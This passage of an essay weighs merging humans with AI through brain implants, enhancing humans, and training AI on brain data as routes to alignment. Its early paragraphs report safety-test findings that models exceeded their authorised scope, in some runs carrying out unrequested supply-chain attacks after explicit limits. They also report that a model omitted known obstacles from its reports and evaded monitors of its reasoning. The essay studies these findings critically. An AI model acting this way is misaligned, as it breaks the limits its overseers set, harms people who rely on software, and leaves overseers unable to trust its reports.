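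Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise red flags* reports that the model had improved in other ways, becoming better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. This resembles a mild form of instrumental convergence, since training that makes a model more persistent at almost any task may also make it more likely to treat a limit as another obstacle. The tests do not show that the model had a hidden goal or tried to stay in control, and niplav's argument about maximisers depends on something closer to that.

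*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the preceding model, gives more encouraging results. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A supporter of merging could take this as a sign that partial alignment is achievable and may be good enough, especially if the remaining mistakes are small and the person can correct them.

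The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result from GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they completed unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after an explicit instruction that anything not on a list was out of bounds. It sometimes identified an action in its reasoning as outside the permitted scope, then justified taking it as harmless or not expressly forbidden.

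The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected that the environment was simulated. Even so, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test and far worse on the institute's. A perfect score on one test of staying within scope was evidently a poor guide to performance on another, which should worry anyone who would rely on such a score before connecting a model to a brain.

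OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes from the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

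These results put current AI somewhere between niplav's aligned AI and the unaligned maximiser. The models mostly do what people ask, but sometimes exceed their authority or give an incomplete account of what they did. This partial alignment is good enough for many uses of AI as a separate tool, because the user can check its work and undo any damage.

A merger would put more strain on it. If an AI component took 1,000 actions a day and had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its authority each time, the chance of at least one breach in a day would be

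1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

These numbers are invented, and many breaches would be trivial. But partial alignment is enough only if someone can find and correct the serious breaches, and that would be less likely if a breach altered the person's judgement.

### Merging as faster interaction

niplav argues that merging would do little to align the AI even if the AI never affected the person's judgement. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, study its internal workings and analyse its behaviour, and an implant would let them do the same things faster. If none of these produces an aligned AI at ordinary speed, doing them faster is unlikely to help much.

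niplav's arithmetic is simple. Let H stand for people's capacity to supervise and A for the capability of the AI they supervise. An implant that makes people twice as effective changes the ratio from H/A to 2H/A. Once the AI becomes twice as capable, the ratio is

2H/2A = H/A,

and the advantage has gone. More generally, an improvement by a factor of k lasts for log₂ k doublings of the AI's capability. A tenfold gain would last a little over three doublings and a thousandfold gain about ten.

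Musk could object that niplav's twofold example is too small, since he hopes to speed up communication by many orders of magnitude. Ten doublings might take years, and people could use that time to solve the alignment problem properly. But supervision depends on understanding as well as communication. A building inspector who receives the plans a thousand times faster still has to work out whether the roof will hold. An implant that improved only the connection would therefore raise H by much less than it sped up communication.

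It also matters who gets the implants. If the researchers who make AI more capable also use them, A will rise along with H. niplav thinks the devices could be very valuable if an organisation concerned with alignment gained a strong lead and supplied them only to others who share that concern. That policy would be hard to reconcile with Musk's promise of an AI extension for everyone who wants one.

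niplav allows that enough extra speed can make a qualitative difference, and came away from the exercise slightly more favourable to implants than before. If pressed, niplav would raise the expected value of researching them for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, though without having thought much about the number. niplav still expected more from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

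Merging with a much larger AI also brings back the control problem, which is the question of how people can keep control of an AI more capable than they are. Suppose someone connects their brain to an external one that does a thousand times as much thinking. Their own brain now has to direct a vastly larger system whose reasoning it can't follow. Calling the combination one mind does not explain how the person's brain would steer the rest.

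A small part can steer a large one if the large one is built to respond, as a ship responds to its rudder, so the AI's greater size alone doesn't show that its goals would prevail. A supporter might also imagine an artificial extension that worked like brain tissue and developed gradually with use, so that the person's values spread through it as it grew. That seems more hopeful than attaching a finished AI, but it differs from the project Musk describes, which connects people to powerful AI in the cloud.

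### People who control the implant

An implant can also serve someone else's goals when the AI works as its makers intended. Whoever designs a two-way device decides what it can read and change, and the surgeon who installs it helps determine where it acts. An AI component could be perfectly aligned with a company or a government and still endanger the person with the implant.

*A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this to whole countries. A government that could read people's thoughts could find dissenters who had never spoken out, and one that could stimulate their brains could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them from forming. Rafferty fears that such a regime would last indefinitely, because nobody inside the country would still have the will to overthrow it.

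Rafferty estimates the risk over the next century by multiplying five probabilities. In the more cautious version, there is a 70% chance that the necessary BCIs become widespread, a 30% chance that some government uses them for mass control, a 5% chance that totalitarian rule spreads worldwide, a 90% chance that it then reaches everyone, and a 90% chance that it lasts:

0.70 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0085.

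That is a little under 1%, and a less cautious set of guesses gives 5.4%. Multiplying the guesses makes the assumptions easy to see but doesn't make them reliable. If the chance of sufficiently powerful BCIs were 20% instead of 70%, the cautious estimate would fall to about 0.24%. A lower figure is defensible because controlling thoughts requires slow and difficult experiments on living brains, and highly capable AI could well arrive first and change the political situation.

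Rafferty (2021), writing in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, adds an argument about what happens over many centuries. Democracies sometimes collapse into dictatorship and dictatorships sometimes fall, so there is movement in both directions. If implants made dictatorships permanent, countries could move only one way. A simple model makes the point clearer. Let p be the chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given century, and q the chance that a dictatorship becomes free. In the long run the share of free countries settles at

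q/(p + q).

When p and q are both 0.2, half the countries are free. If implants reduce q to 0.02, the share drops to about 9%. If they reduce q to zero, eventually no countries are free.

The result depends on p staying above zero. Free countries might make themselves more secure by requiring generals and ministers to prove their loyalty to the constitution under a brain scan that independent inspectors could check. National leaders might use the same method to show that they were keeping to an arms treaty. These uses would need reliable reading of complex thoughts and would create other problems, but they suggest that the technology could help free countries as well as dictators. Total control would also require cheap two-way devices in a large part of the population, and people might learn to think in ways that a detector would miss.

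Rafferty considers defences such as bans on non-medical implants and social stigma against them. Outsiders might also find ways to disable implants that a government had forced on people, disconnecting wearers whether or not they wished it. Rafferty is not very confident in any of these defences, and notes that governments often set aside legal protections in a crisis. Musk's plan to give everyone a link would not remove this danger. It would reduce any one user's advantage over the others, but it would also put the devices in people's heads, which is the hardest part of a dictator's work.

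## The case for enhancing the person, and whether values survive it

A merger puts an AI's goals and a person's goals into one system, and most objections to it concern the AI's goals. Enhancement avoids those objections by leaving the AI out. Its supporters would start with someone whose motives are already acceptable and make that person more intelligent, perhaps by editing genes or adding brain tissue. Safety then depends on whether those motives survive the change.

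### Choosing motives by choosing whom to enhance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI that far exceeds human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach augmentation and lists it as one of four ways to give a superintelligence acceptable motives. Developers could "select an agent that already has an acceptable motivation system" and raise its intelligence, taking care not to corrupt its motives in the process. Alternatively, they could write rules or goals directly into the system, give it modest aims such as answering questions from inside a sealed computer, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want if they thought about it for long enough.

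Augmentation is attractive because nobody has to write down what people value. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, imagines a superintelligent robot with a rule against letting humans come to harm. The robot might decide that the safest course is to put everyone into a coma. A decent person given the same rule would know that it didn't mean this, even without an explicit exception for comas.

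Danaher still thinks augmentation is an unsatisfactory solution. It might be wonderful to make Florence Nightingale superintelligent and a nightmare to do the same to Hitler. Lesser flaws than Hitler's could also grow with each round of enhancement, and the process might corrupt even someone who started out kind. A superintelligent human might come to believe that bringing people into existence is wrong (anti-natalism) and conclude that human extinction would be best.

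Developers may not get to choose augmentation. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, points out that the method is available only if technology for enhancing minds arrives before powerful AI built from scratch. One participant argued that an engineered AI with years of testing would be a safer starting point than a software copy of a human brain, because its developers could trace how its safeguards worked. That is a fair point about inspection, but some of OpenAI's models exceeded their authority even though engineers can test them far more freely than anyone could test a person.

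### Bostrom's doubts about implants

Bostrom does not expect BCIs to produce superintelligence. *SRG 4*, the same group's notes on an earlier chapter, gives his reasons: the health risks are substantial, the senses already carry information into the brain very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. The retina alone can send nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large area of the brain specialises in interpreting them. A healthy person can therefore get most of the benefits of an implant by looking at a screen, without surgery.

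Musk could reply that he is mainly concerned with output, which is far slower than what the retina takes in. But Bostrom argues that people would learn and think much faster only if the parts of the brain that make sense of information also improved, and those parts make up almost all of the brain. A device that did all this work would amount to a human-level AI, and it would not need to be implanted in a person.

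This also makes it hard to enhance someone with computer hardware without merging them with an AI. A chip that stores telephone numbers has no goals, but one that does most of someone's planning might well have learned tendencies of its own, which would give the person an AI component. niplav adds that Bostrom's chapter is about whether interfaces could create superintelligence and does not settle whether the result would be aligned.

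Bostrom considers genetic methods more promising. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would select embryos over many rounds within a single human generation. In genetic "spell-checking", they would remove the mutations throughout human genomes. He thinks such techniques might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

### Smarter people to work on alignment

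Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that enhanced people should solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. They make this proposal in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the problem is solvable, but that today's researchers are bad at telling whether they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold.

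Ordinary science survives such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, so somebody would have to get it right without that correction. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, before satellite clocks confirmed it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might also learn to notice when they were rationalising, until they no longer expected an idea to work when it would fail.

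Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", because the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. A modestly enhanced researcher would still have a human brain and human emotions. The researcher would need to be clever enough to design a superintelligence with stable, good aims, but would not have to become one. This answers the objection that someone with an IQ of 200 could never control an AI with an IQ of 2,000, because an AI with the right aims would not need controlling.

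AI companies plan instead to have AI systems do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could reliably check its answer. Enhanced people would at least start with human motives. A defender of the companies' plan can argue that AI systems are easier to supervise, because engineers can copy, rerun and monitor them in ways that no one should accept for a person.

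*Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that creating a biological superintelligence before human-level AI would avoid the alignment problem entirely. It uses the term for any superhuman intelligence that works much as a human brain does, even if it runs on a computer. This includes detailed software copies of individual brains, looser simulations of how brains work in general, brains with implants, and organic brains that biotechnology has made larger or more capable.

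That is too quick, because the four differ greatly in how likely they are to have human motives. An exact copy of a kind woman's brain might well share her kindness, but a rough simulation of brains in general has no particular person's good character to inherit. niplav suggests a spectrum from biological humans to people with BCIs, then copied brains, then AI systems that imitate people, with trust decreasing at each step, especially in unfamiliar situations.

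### How enhancement could change what a person wants

The most direct threat to a person's motives is a side effect of enhancement. Intelligence and motives do not occupy separate parts of the brain, so a change meant for one could easily affect the other. Some of the best human evidence comes from dopamine agonists, drugs for Parkinson's disease that imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward.

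Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada for problem gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. At least one of these affected 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others. The study assessed patients at only one point in time, so it could not show whether the disorders began before or after patients took the drug. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed patients over time. Among patients with no such disorder at the start, about 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed one within five years, compared with about 12% of those who had never taken an agonist. The disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug.

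A treatment for stiffness and tremor can evidently give a careful person an urge to gamble. But these patients had a disease that damages the dopamine system, and the drugs did not make them more intelligent. They could also stop taking the drugs, whereas someone with edited genes could not reverse the change. The studies therefore show that motives are easy to disturb by accident, but not how often enhancement would disturb them.

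Studies of healthy people are a little closer to the case of enhancement. Crockett and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable effects of serotonin and dopamine on the valuation of harm in moral decision making*, gave 175 volunteers a single dose of a drug or a placebo, then asked them whether they would accept more painful electric shocks, for themselves or a stranger, in return for more money. Citalopram, an antidepressant, made people less willing to inflict pain on themselves or the stranger for money. Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, reduced their usual tendency to spare the stranger more than themselves. The effects were specific and temporary, and one was arguably an improvement, so enhancement could shift someone's morals in either direction.

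Selective breeding shows a related danger. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant cited chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors to show how far selection can push a trait. Another pointed out that the chickens' size causes serious health problems. The first replied that breeders had accepted poor health in exchange for growth and could have chosen differently. Parents and governments that wanted clever children might be tempted to make a similar trade.

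Enhancement could also change someone's aims by improving their understanding. niplav worries about ontological crises, in which a person's picture of the world changes so much that their old aims stop making sense. A monk who has devoted his life to doing God's will faces such a crisis if he stops believing in God. He might keep his kindness and find new reasons for it, or he might decide that nothing matters. Someone who suddenly understood far more about the world could face many of these crises, and have nobody to ask for advice who had been through them.

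Some of these changes would be improvements. A slave owner who read widely and freed his slaves had changed his values, and few people would want him to change them back. It is hard to tell whether such a change counts as value drift when the earlier self could not have followed the argument for it. People without enhancement could not follow the argument either, so they would have to judge the enhanced person by conduct. A participant in the LessWrong discussion feared that an enhanced person who could not explain their new values might resort to deception.

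Power is a threat even if the person's brain and beliefs stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the risk of a power grab, and would choose people who were already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and place them in an institution with good incentives. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested how power affects leaders on a small scale. Leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves at a cost to the group. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders made more selfish decisions when they had more followers or more options. In a second experiment, with 240 people, more honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

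DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found a more hopeful result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, power was associated with more selfish behaviour among people who cared little about being moral, but not among those who saw it as central to who they were. Carefully selecting whom to enhance might therefore help. But both studies involved modest power and small stakes, and neither changed anyone's intelligence. An enhanced person might hold power for decades and could be better at avoiding scrutiny than any of the participants.

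A person might also gain intelligence without gaining the wisdom to use it. niplav notes that many people building advanced AI are extremely intelligent. If their work endangers everyone, intelligence has not been enough to make them stop. But niplav also considers that wisdom may not be a separate quality and that these people may not have heard or absorbed the arguments, in which case greater intelligence would help. Genetics gives some reason to expect intelligence to increase more than wisdom. The LessWrong contributor who cited the chickens notes that the genes behind personality interact in complicated ways, so scientists would need more data to edit personality than to raise intelligence.

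### Small losses over many steps

Enhancement would probably happen in stages, and a small loss at each stage can become a large one. Suppose that every step preserves 98% of what matters in a person's values. After 20 steps the share left is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%,

and after 50 steps it is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

Nobody has measured such a loss, and 98% is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that losing 2% of someone's values does 2% of the damage of losing them all. The reading group's notes mention a more pessimistic view, that values are like a telephone number, where one wrong digit makes the rest almost useless. People disagree about how far this is true of values. The damage may depend on which value is lost, since someone could lose their interest in opera and remain much the same person, but might be dangerous if they lost only their concern for strangers.

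The best reply is that people can notice their mistakes and repair them. Suppose that after each step the person restores a fraction r of everything lost so far. The share preserved, s, settles where repairs balance losses:

s = r/(0.02 + 0.98r).

If the person restores a tenth of the missing values after each step, the share of values kept settles at about 85%. If they restore only a hundredth, it falls to about 34%. Drift over many steps therefore depends as much on the person's ability to notice and repair it as on the size of each loss.

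Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has developed an argument of this kind for AI. In his scheme, a person works with many copies of an AI assistant to do tasks that neither could do alone. Developers train a new assistant to reproduce the team's work, then repeat the process with the new assistant. According to *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a central assumption is that amplification, the teamwork step, robustly preserves alignment.

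Christiano's hope rests on corrigibility, which *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* describes roughly as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. According to Longterm Wiki's *Corrigibility*, a summary of his post, he argues that corrigibility forms a broad "basin of attraction". An agent that wants to stay correctable has a reason to fix any small fault that makes it less so, much as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push. An enhanced person who wanted to remain honest might likewise correct themselves if they noticed that they were shading the truth more often after their latest treatment.

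In a critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky objects that a system made entirely of aligned parts need not be aligned. Each member of a team might do one harmless piece of a calculation while the team as a whole ran a powerful search for something terrible that none of them understood. A single enhanced mind could have a similar problem if each new habit of thought seemed sensible but the combination did not.

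*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* denies that preserving alignment is a valid concept. A clerk who has never stolen, for example, may be honest, or may never have had access to the safe. If lack of opportunity explains the record, the clerk had no honesty for a promotion to preserve.

Supporters can answer that each step need only be small. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each AI would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, not a vastly more intelligent one. An enhanced person would likewise only have to judge whether the next treatment was safe. But someone who compares each version of themselves only with the one before can approve every step and still end up far from where they started. Small differences add up in the same way when a carpenter cuts each board to match the last one instead of measuring them all against the first.

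A person could use a similar method by writing down their values and their views on acceptable change before the first enhancement treatment, and by letting unenhanced friends pause the programme. The repair argument is strongest with such outside checks, because a fault in someone's values can also remove the wish to repair it, and Christiano's basin argument no longer applies once that wish is gone.

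### Brain tissue, machinery or both

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, March 2025) compares adding a computer interface to a brain with adding a brain organoid, a piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The paper presents a theoretical model without experimental data. It rates each method on how much information it lets a person process, whether it threatens their identity, and whether their consent remains authentic.

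Kitamura assumes that adding more organoid tissue always increases the risk to identity, and that a person's own brain must do any thinking that determines whether consent is valid. On the first assumption, organoids could add unlimited capacity but at a growing risk to identity. On the second, a computer could add unlimited capacity but not unlimited consent, because the brain has to keep up with it. If Φ is the capacity of the natural brain and g is the function that gives a person's capacity for consent, then

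consent capacity ≤ g(Φ, Φ),

however powerful the computer becomes. A signature on a contract means little if the software has read all 10,000 pages and the person could follow only 50.

Kitamura therefore favours a hybrid. If someone needs 100 extra units of capacity, organoids alone would have to supply all of them, whereas a hybrid might use 40 units of organoid and 60 of computer. The smaller organoid would pose less risk to identity, and it would still raise the limit on consent because, in the model, organoid tissue counts as part of the person's brain. Kitamura expects AI ability to grow exponentially and interfaces alone to fall behind at some point, leaving organoids and hybrids as the only ways to compete.

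The conclusions depend heavily on how the model counts risk. It gives interfaces an identity risk of zero because it ties that risk to organoid size alone, so a device that rewrote someone's desires would also score zero. Kitamura also says that consent in the hybrid has no upper limit because capacity for consent rises with organoid size. But that capacity could keep rising and still never pass some ceiling, so the conclusion needs a further assumption. And if people must keep enlarging the organoid to understand what they are agreeing to, the risk to identity keeps growing too, and the hybrid would only slow that growth.

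### Whether the enhanced person is the same person

Even if someone's values survived enhancement, the person might not, a problem the philosopher Susan Schneider raises in *Artificial You* (2019). Many enthusiasts for radical enhancement believe that a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, which could continue in a different material. Schneider argues that, on this view, a treatment that changes most of the pattern might end the person's life and replace them with a cleverer successor. Anyone who holds the view would have to say how much change a person can survive.

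She also argues that having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person. If a machine scanned a woman's brain and built a perfect copy while she was still alive, the woman and the copy would have the same pattern, but they could not both be her, because one might be in Paris while the other was in Rome. Someone who replaced their brain with a computer therefore could not count on surviving just because the computer remembered their childhood.

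The main reply is that a person could survive the change if it were gradual. According to an online summary of his essay *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers prefers gradual uploading, in which artificial parts replace a brain little by little, and considers it a form of survival. The person would keep talking, remembering and making plans throughout, with no obvious moment of death. Most people also believe that an 80-year-old is the same person she was at eight, although almost everything about her mind has changed.

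Gradual change makes survival more plausible, but it does not settle how much of the original has to remain, because many small changes can still add up to a complete replacement. Schneider's doubts are most serious for mergers in which software replaces large parts of the mind, and much less serious for a researcher who becomes somewhat better at mathematics.

Whether the person survives can also be a separate question from whether the result is safe. A Parkinson's patient who starts gambling after taking a new drug is the same man with different urges. A software successor might be a different person who still has the original's values. Other people would have more to fear from a change in values, but the person deciding whether to have the operation obviously has reason to care about surviving it.

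### Time and the race to build AI

The most practical objection is that enhancement would arrive too late. The LessWrong contributor who cited the chickens, and whose company works on gene editing, estimates that scientists could be five to eight years from producing healthy, unusually altruistic "supergeniuses". They still lack a reliable way to turn an edited stem cell into an embryo, and one project that might provide it needed another $4 million for tests on primates. If the children started work at 25, the first would do so roughly 30 to 33 years after the estimate. Enhancing adults would be faster but, according to a comment on *Biological superintelligence*, harder and more limited.

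Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They say their plan can't run alongside AI development, because even greatly enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against companies building AI. They want governments to stop that race first. They consider enhancement uncertain but worth much more investment, and recommend exploring other approaches.

Enhancement could also speed up the AI race. A child whose genes were edited for intelligence might grow up to work for an AI company, since those companies pay well. Even the plan's intended use carries some of this risk, because people who learned to design an aligned superintelligence would probably also learn a good deal about designing superintelligence in general. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the arguments in Bostrom's book, includes both the argument that cognitive enhancement might prepare people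 for superintelligence and the argument that developing enhancement could be dangerous because it is itself a path to superintelligence. Human biology does limit the speed of this path, since enhanced people can't be copied rapidly in large numbers as software can.

A long halt would also have risks. One participant in the LessWrong discussion feared that existing technology could let authoritarian governments spread and become permanent during it, much as Rafferty fears that brain implants could. The gene-editing contributor doubted this, because the world had become more democratic and prosperous over time. He also thought alignment was most likely to come from capable people working on it now, but that it would be a pity to win a pause in AI development and have no plan for using it.

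## The case for a limited link between brain and AI

People who reject merging and doubt that enhancement will arrive in time may still see a use for brain-computer interfaces. They would keep the AI as a separate system that its users can check and switch off, and would use the interface to teach the AI about people or to restrain it. Long calls this an alignment aid. Bostrom's doubts about implants are a weak objection to it, because it doesn't require anyone to keep pace with AI.

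### Three uses for brain data

Long developed most of his proposals in conversation with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. AI models learn about people mainly from what they write and do, which leaves out most of what they think. Someone who answers questions at a computer for half an hour produces a few pages of text. A brain-computer interface (BCI) recording of the same half hour would add far more data, although Hubinger asks how much of it would be meaningful after the noise was removed. Brain data might also be a better kind of data, because a model trained only on text can learn to produce the right sentences through a process no person would use, and then go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

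One proposal extends imitation, in which a model learns to predict the words a person wrote in reply to a question. Long suggests also recording the person's brain activity and training the model to predict some of it along with the words. Suppose two doctors write the same prescription, one after working through the diagnosis and the other out of habit. Their brain activity presumably differs, so a model trained to predict it as well as the words would have to learn something about that difference. Alternatively, the model could receive the recording as an extra input and predict only the words, which Hubinger considers a little tricky because developers don't usually set up training that way. Either method could serve Christiano's amplification scheme, where an assistant that copied a person's reasoning as well as their words might lose less at each step.

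Another proposal is to use brain recordings when training AI on human approval. Developers often train a model by showing people its answers and rewarding the ones they like. In a related scheme called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. A yes or no conveys at most one bit of information, but a recording of the judge's brain might also reveal doubt, amusement or disgust. Developers could train a second model to predict those reactions, then reward the main model for answers that would produce good ones. An answer the judge approved with misgivings would score lower than one she approved gladly. Long leaves open whether this would be much better than asking for a score from 1 to 10, which can carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and needs no headset. To improve on such a score, brain data would have to reveal something that judges can't easily put into a number.

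The most ambitious use is value learning, in which the AI tries to work out what a person values. Behaviour alone fits too many explanations. A man who skips the gym every evening may not care about his health, or may care a great deal but be exhausted. Developers could record his brain while he makes such choices and look for an account of his values that predicts both the choices and the recordings. Signs of regret would count against the theory that he doesn't care. Long hopes the extra data would rule out some accounts, even if nobody can find a place in the brain that stores values in readable form. He gives few details, because they would depend on how the brain represents value.

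### Matching a signal to a judgement

Brain recordings come without labels, so before developers can treat a signal as approval, they have to match it to approval by some other means, usually by asking the person. This is the grounding problem. Of the three uses, only imitation may avoid it, because a model can learn to predict a raw recording without anyone knowing what the recording means.

Knowing where in the brain a signal comes from helps only a little in working out what it means. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper on training AI with brain data, Donoso (2026) warns that inferring a mental process from activity in a particular region is not straightforward. The insula, for instance, plays a part in several emotions and in sensing the state of the body, so activity there might reflect disgust at an answer or physical discomfort from sitting in a hard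 chair.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how grounding works in practice. Ten volunteers wore EEG caps while they compared AI-generated images with the requests that had produced them. They pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied, and the researchers discarded trials in which someone changed their mind on a second look. The researchers then trained decoders on brain activity from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. The best decoder predicted the rating correctly 80.68% of the time, against about 50% for guessing.

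The researchers used this decoder to decide when an image generator should try again. If the viewer's brain activity suggested dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the request and the generator produced another image. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that satisfied viewers rose from 64.76% on the first attempt to 92.38% at the end. Scores rose for all seven generators, but comparing them with the first attempt doesn't show how much of the gain came from the brain signal rather than from having several tries. The signal also indicated only that something was wrong, so the language model had to guess what.

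The decoder learned about satisfaction only from the volunteers' button presses, so if they had pressed "satisfied" out of politeness, it would have learned to detect politeness. Brain signals are therefore a poor independent check on what people say they want, at least when their own reports supply the labels. The method could still help people who can't press a button, such as those with advanced ALS. Zhang and colleagues have these users in mind, although all ten volunteers were healthy. Donoso suggests that brain data is worth collecting if it costs less than behavioural data or reveals something that behaviour can't. For users who can press a button, the decoder does neither, because it only predicts what they would press and is wrong a fifth of the time.

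### Results from training with brain data

The image generators in that experiment learned nothing from the brain signals, because the researchers left their internal settings unchanged. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, went further and trained a simulated robot arm on such signals. The arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting other objects. Kim used error-related potentials, which are brain responses that occur when someone notices a mistake. A decoder estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error, and the arm received a reward of

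1 − p,

combined with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. An arm with a detailed reward designed by hand managed 54%, while one that received only the rewards for success and penalties for collisions never succeeded.

Noisy brain signals can teach a machine something useful. But the success rates varied widely between runs, and Kim replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot, so none of them were reacting to what the simulated arm did.

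Other researchers have trained speech models to predict brain activity. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, to record people as they listen to speech. The model receives the same audio, and training adjusts it to reduce

Σ (predicted response − recorded response)²,

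summed over many small regions of the brain. The researchers trained a separate model for each participant. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports progress with the same general approach. "Brain alignment" in this field means a match between activity in the model and activity in the brain. It doesn't mean that the model acts as people want.

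*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that training on fMRI also helps models predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which capture much faster changes. Because the gain carried over between two very different measurements, the models had probably learned something about the brain and not just features specific to the scanner. Donoso adds that other studies, from 2025, improved models with data from as few as six or eight people.

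These experiments concern robot control, images, speech and language. They don't test whether brain data makes a model more honest or less likely to exceed its authority. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, proposes a way to apply it to general AI models, though without an experiment. Training would maximise

R + αB − βD,

where R is a predicted human rating, B is a brain signal related to how much someone values an answer, and D is how far the model has moved from its starting point. The numbers α and β set how much B and D count.

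Donoso sees an advantage in signals that require no deliberate judgement, as some of these do, but that could equally be a drawback. People can feel a rush of pleasure at gossip they would rather not have heard, and a model trained with a large α might learn to supply gossip. Donoso also expects that another model would often have to predict B, because training generates many answers that nobody has read while wearing a sensor. The main model could then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

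*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways neuroscience might make AI safer, including fine-tuning on brain data and inferring the goals that shape the brain's learning. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals in their field as embryonic, and warn that copying the brain indiscriminately would also copy human bias and aggression. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that 16 researchers and specialists expected the most valuable neurotechnologies to take longest to develop, and feared that the hardware would arrive after AI with general human-level abilities. Simple EEG, however, already exists, and Donoso thinks that adding it to ordinary rating sessions would cost little.

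### An AI that no longer needs to ask

Better data about people could also make an AI less inclined to consult them. In a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to serve a person's goals while remaining uncertain what those goals are. The uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Let u be the value of some action to the person, with doing nothing worth zero. Acting without permission has an expected value of E[u]. If the AI asks, and the person allows only actions that are good for them, the expected value is

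E[max(u, 0)],

which is never lower.

Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 and asking is worth 6, so asking gains 4. Now suppose that brain data raises the estimated chance that the action is worth 10 to 99%. Acting at once is then worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so asking gains 0.1. If interrupting the person reduces the value by more than 0.1, the AI will act without asking.

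Acting without asking does little harm if the AI's confidence is justified, because the person would nearly always have agreed. But if a decoder has mistaken excitement for approval, the AI is confident and wrong, and it skips the question that would have exposed the mistake. Developers could require it to ask before any serious action, however sure it was, but they would still have to get the AI to respect that rule, and brain data doesn't solve that problem.

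### What read-only access leaves open

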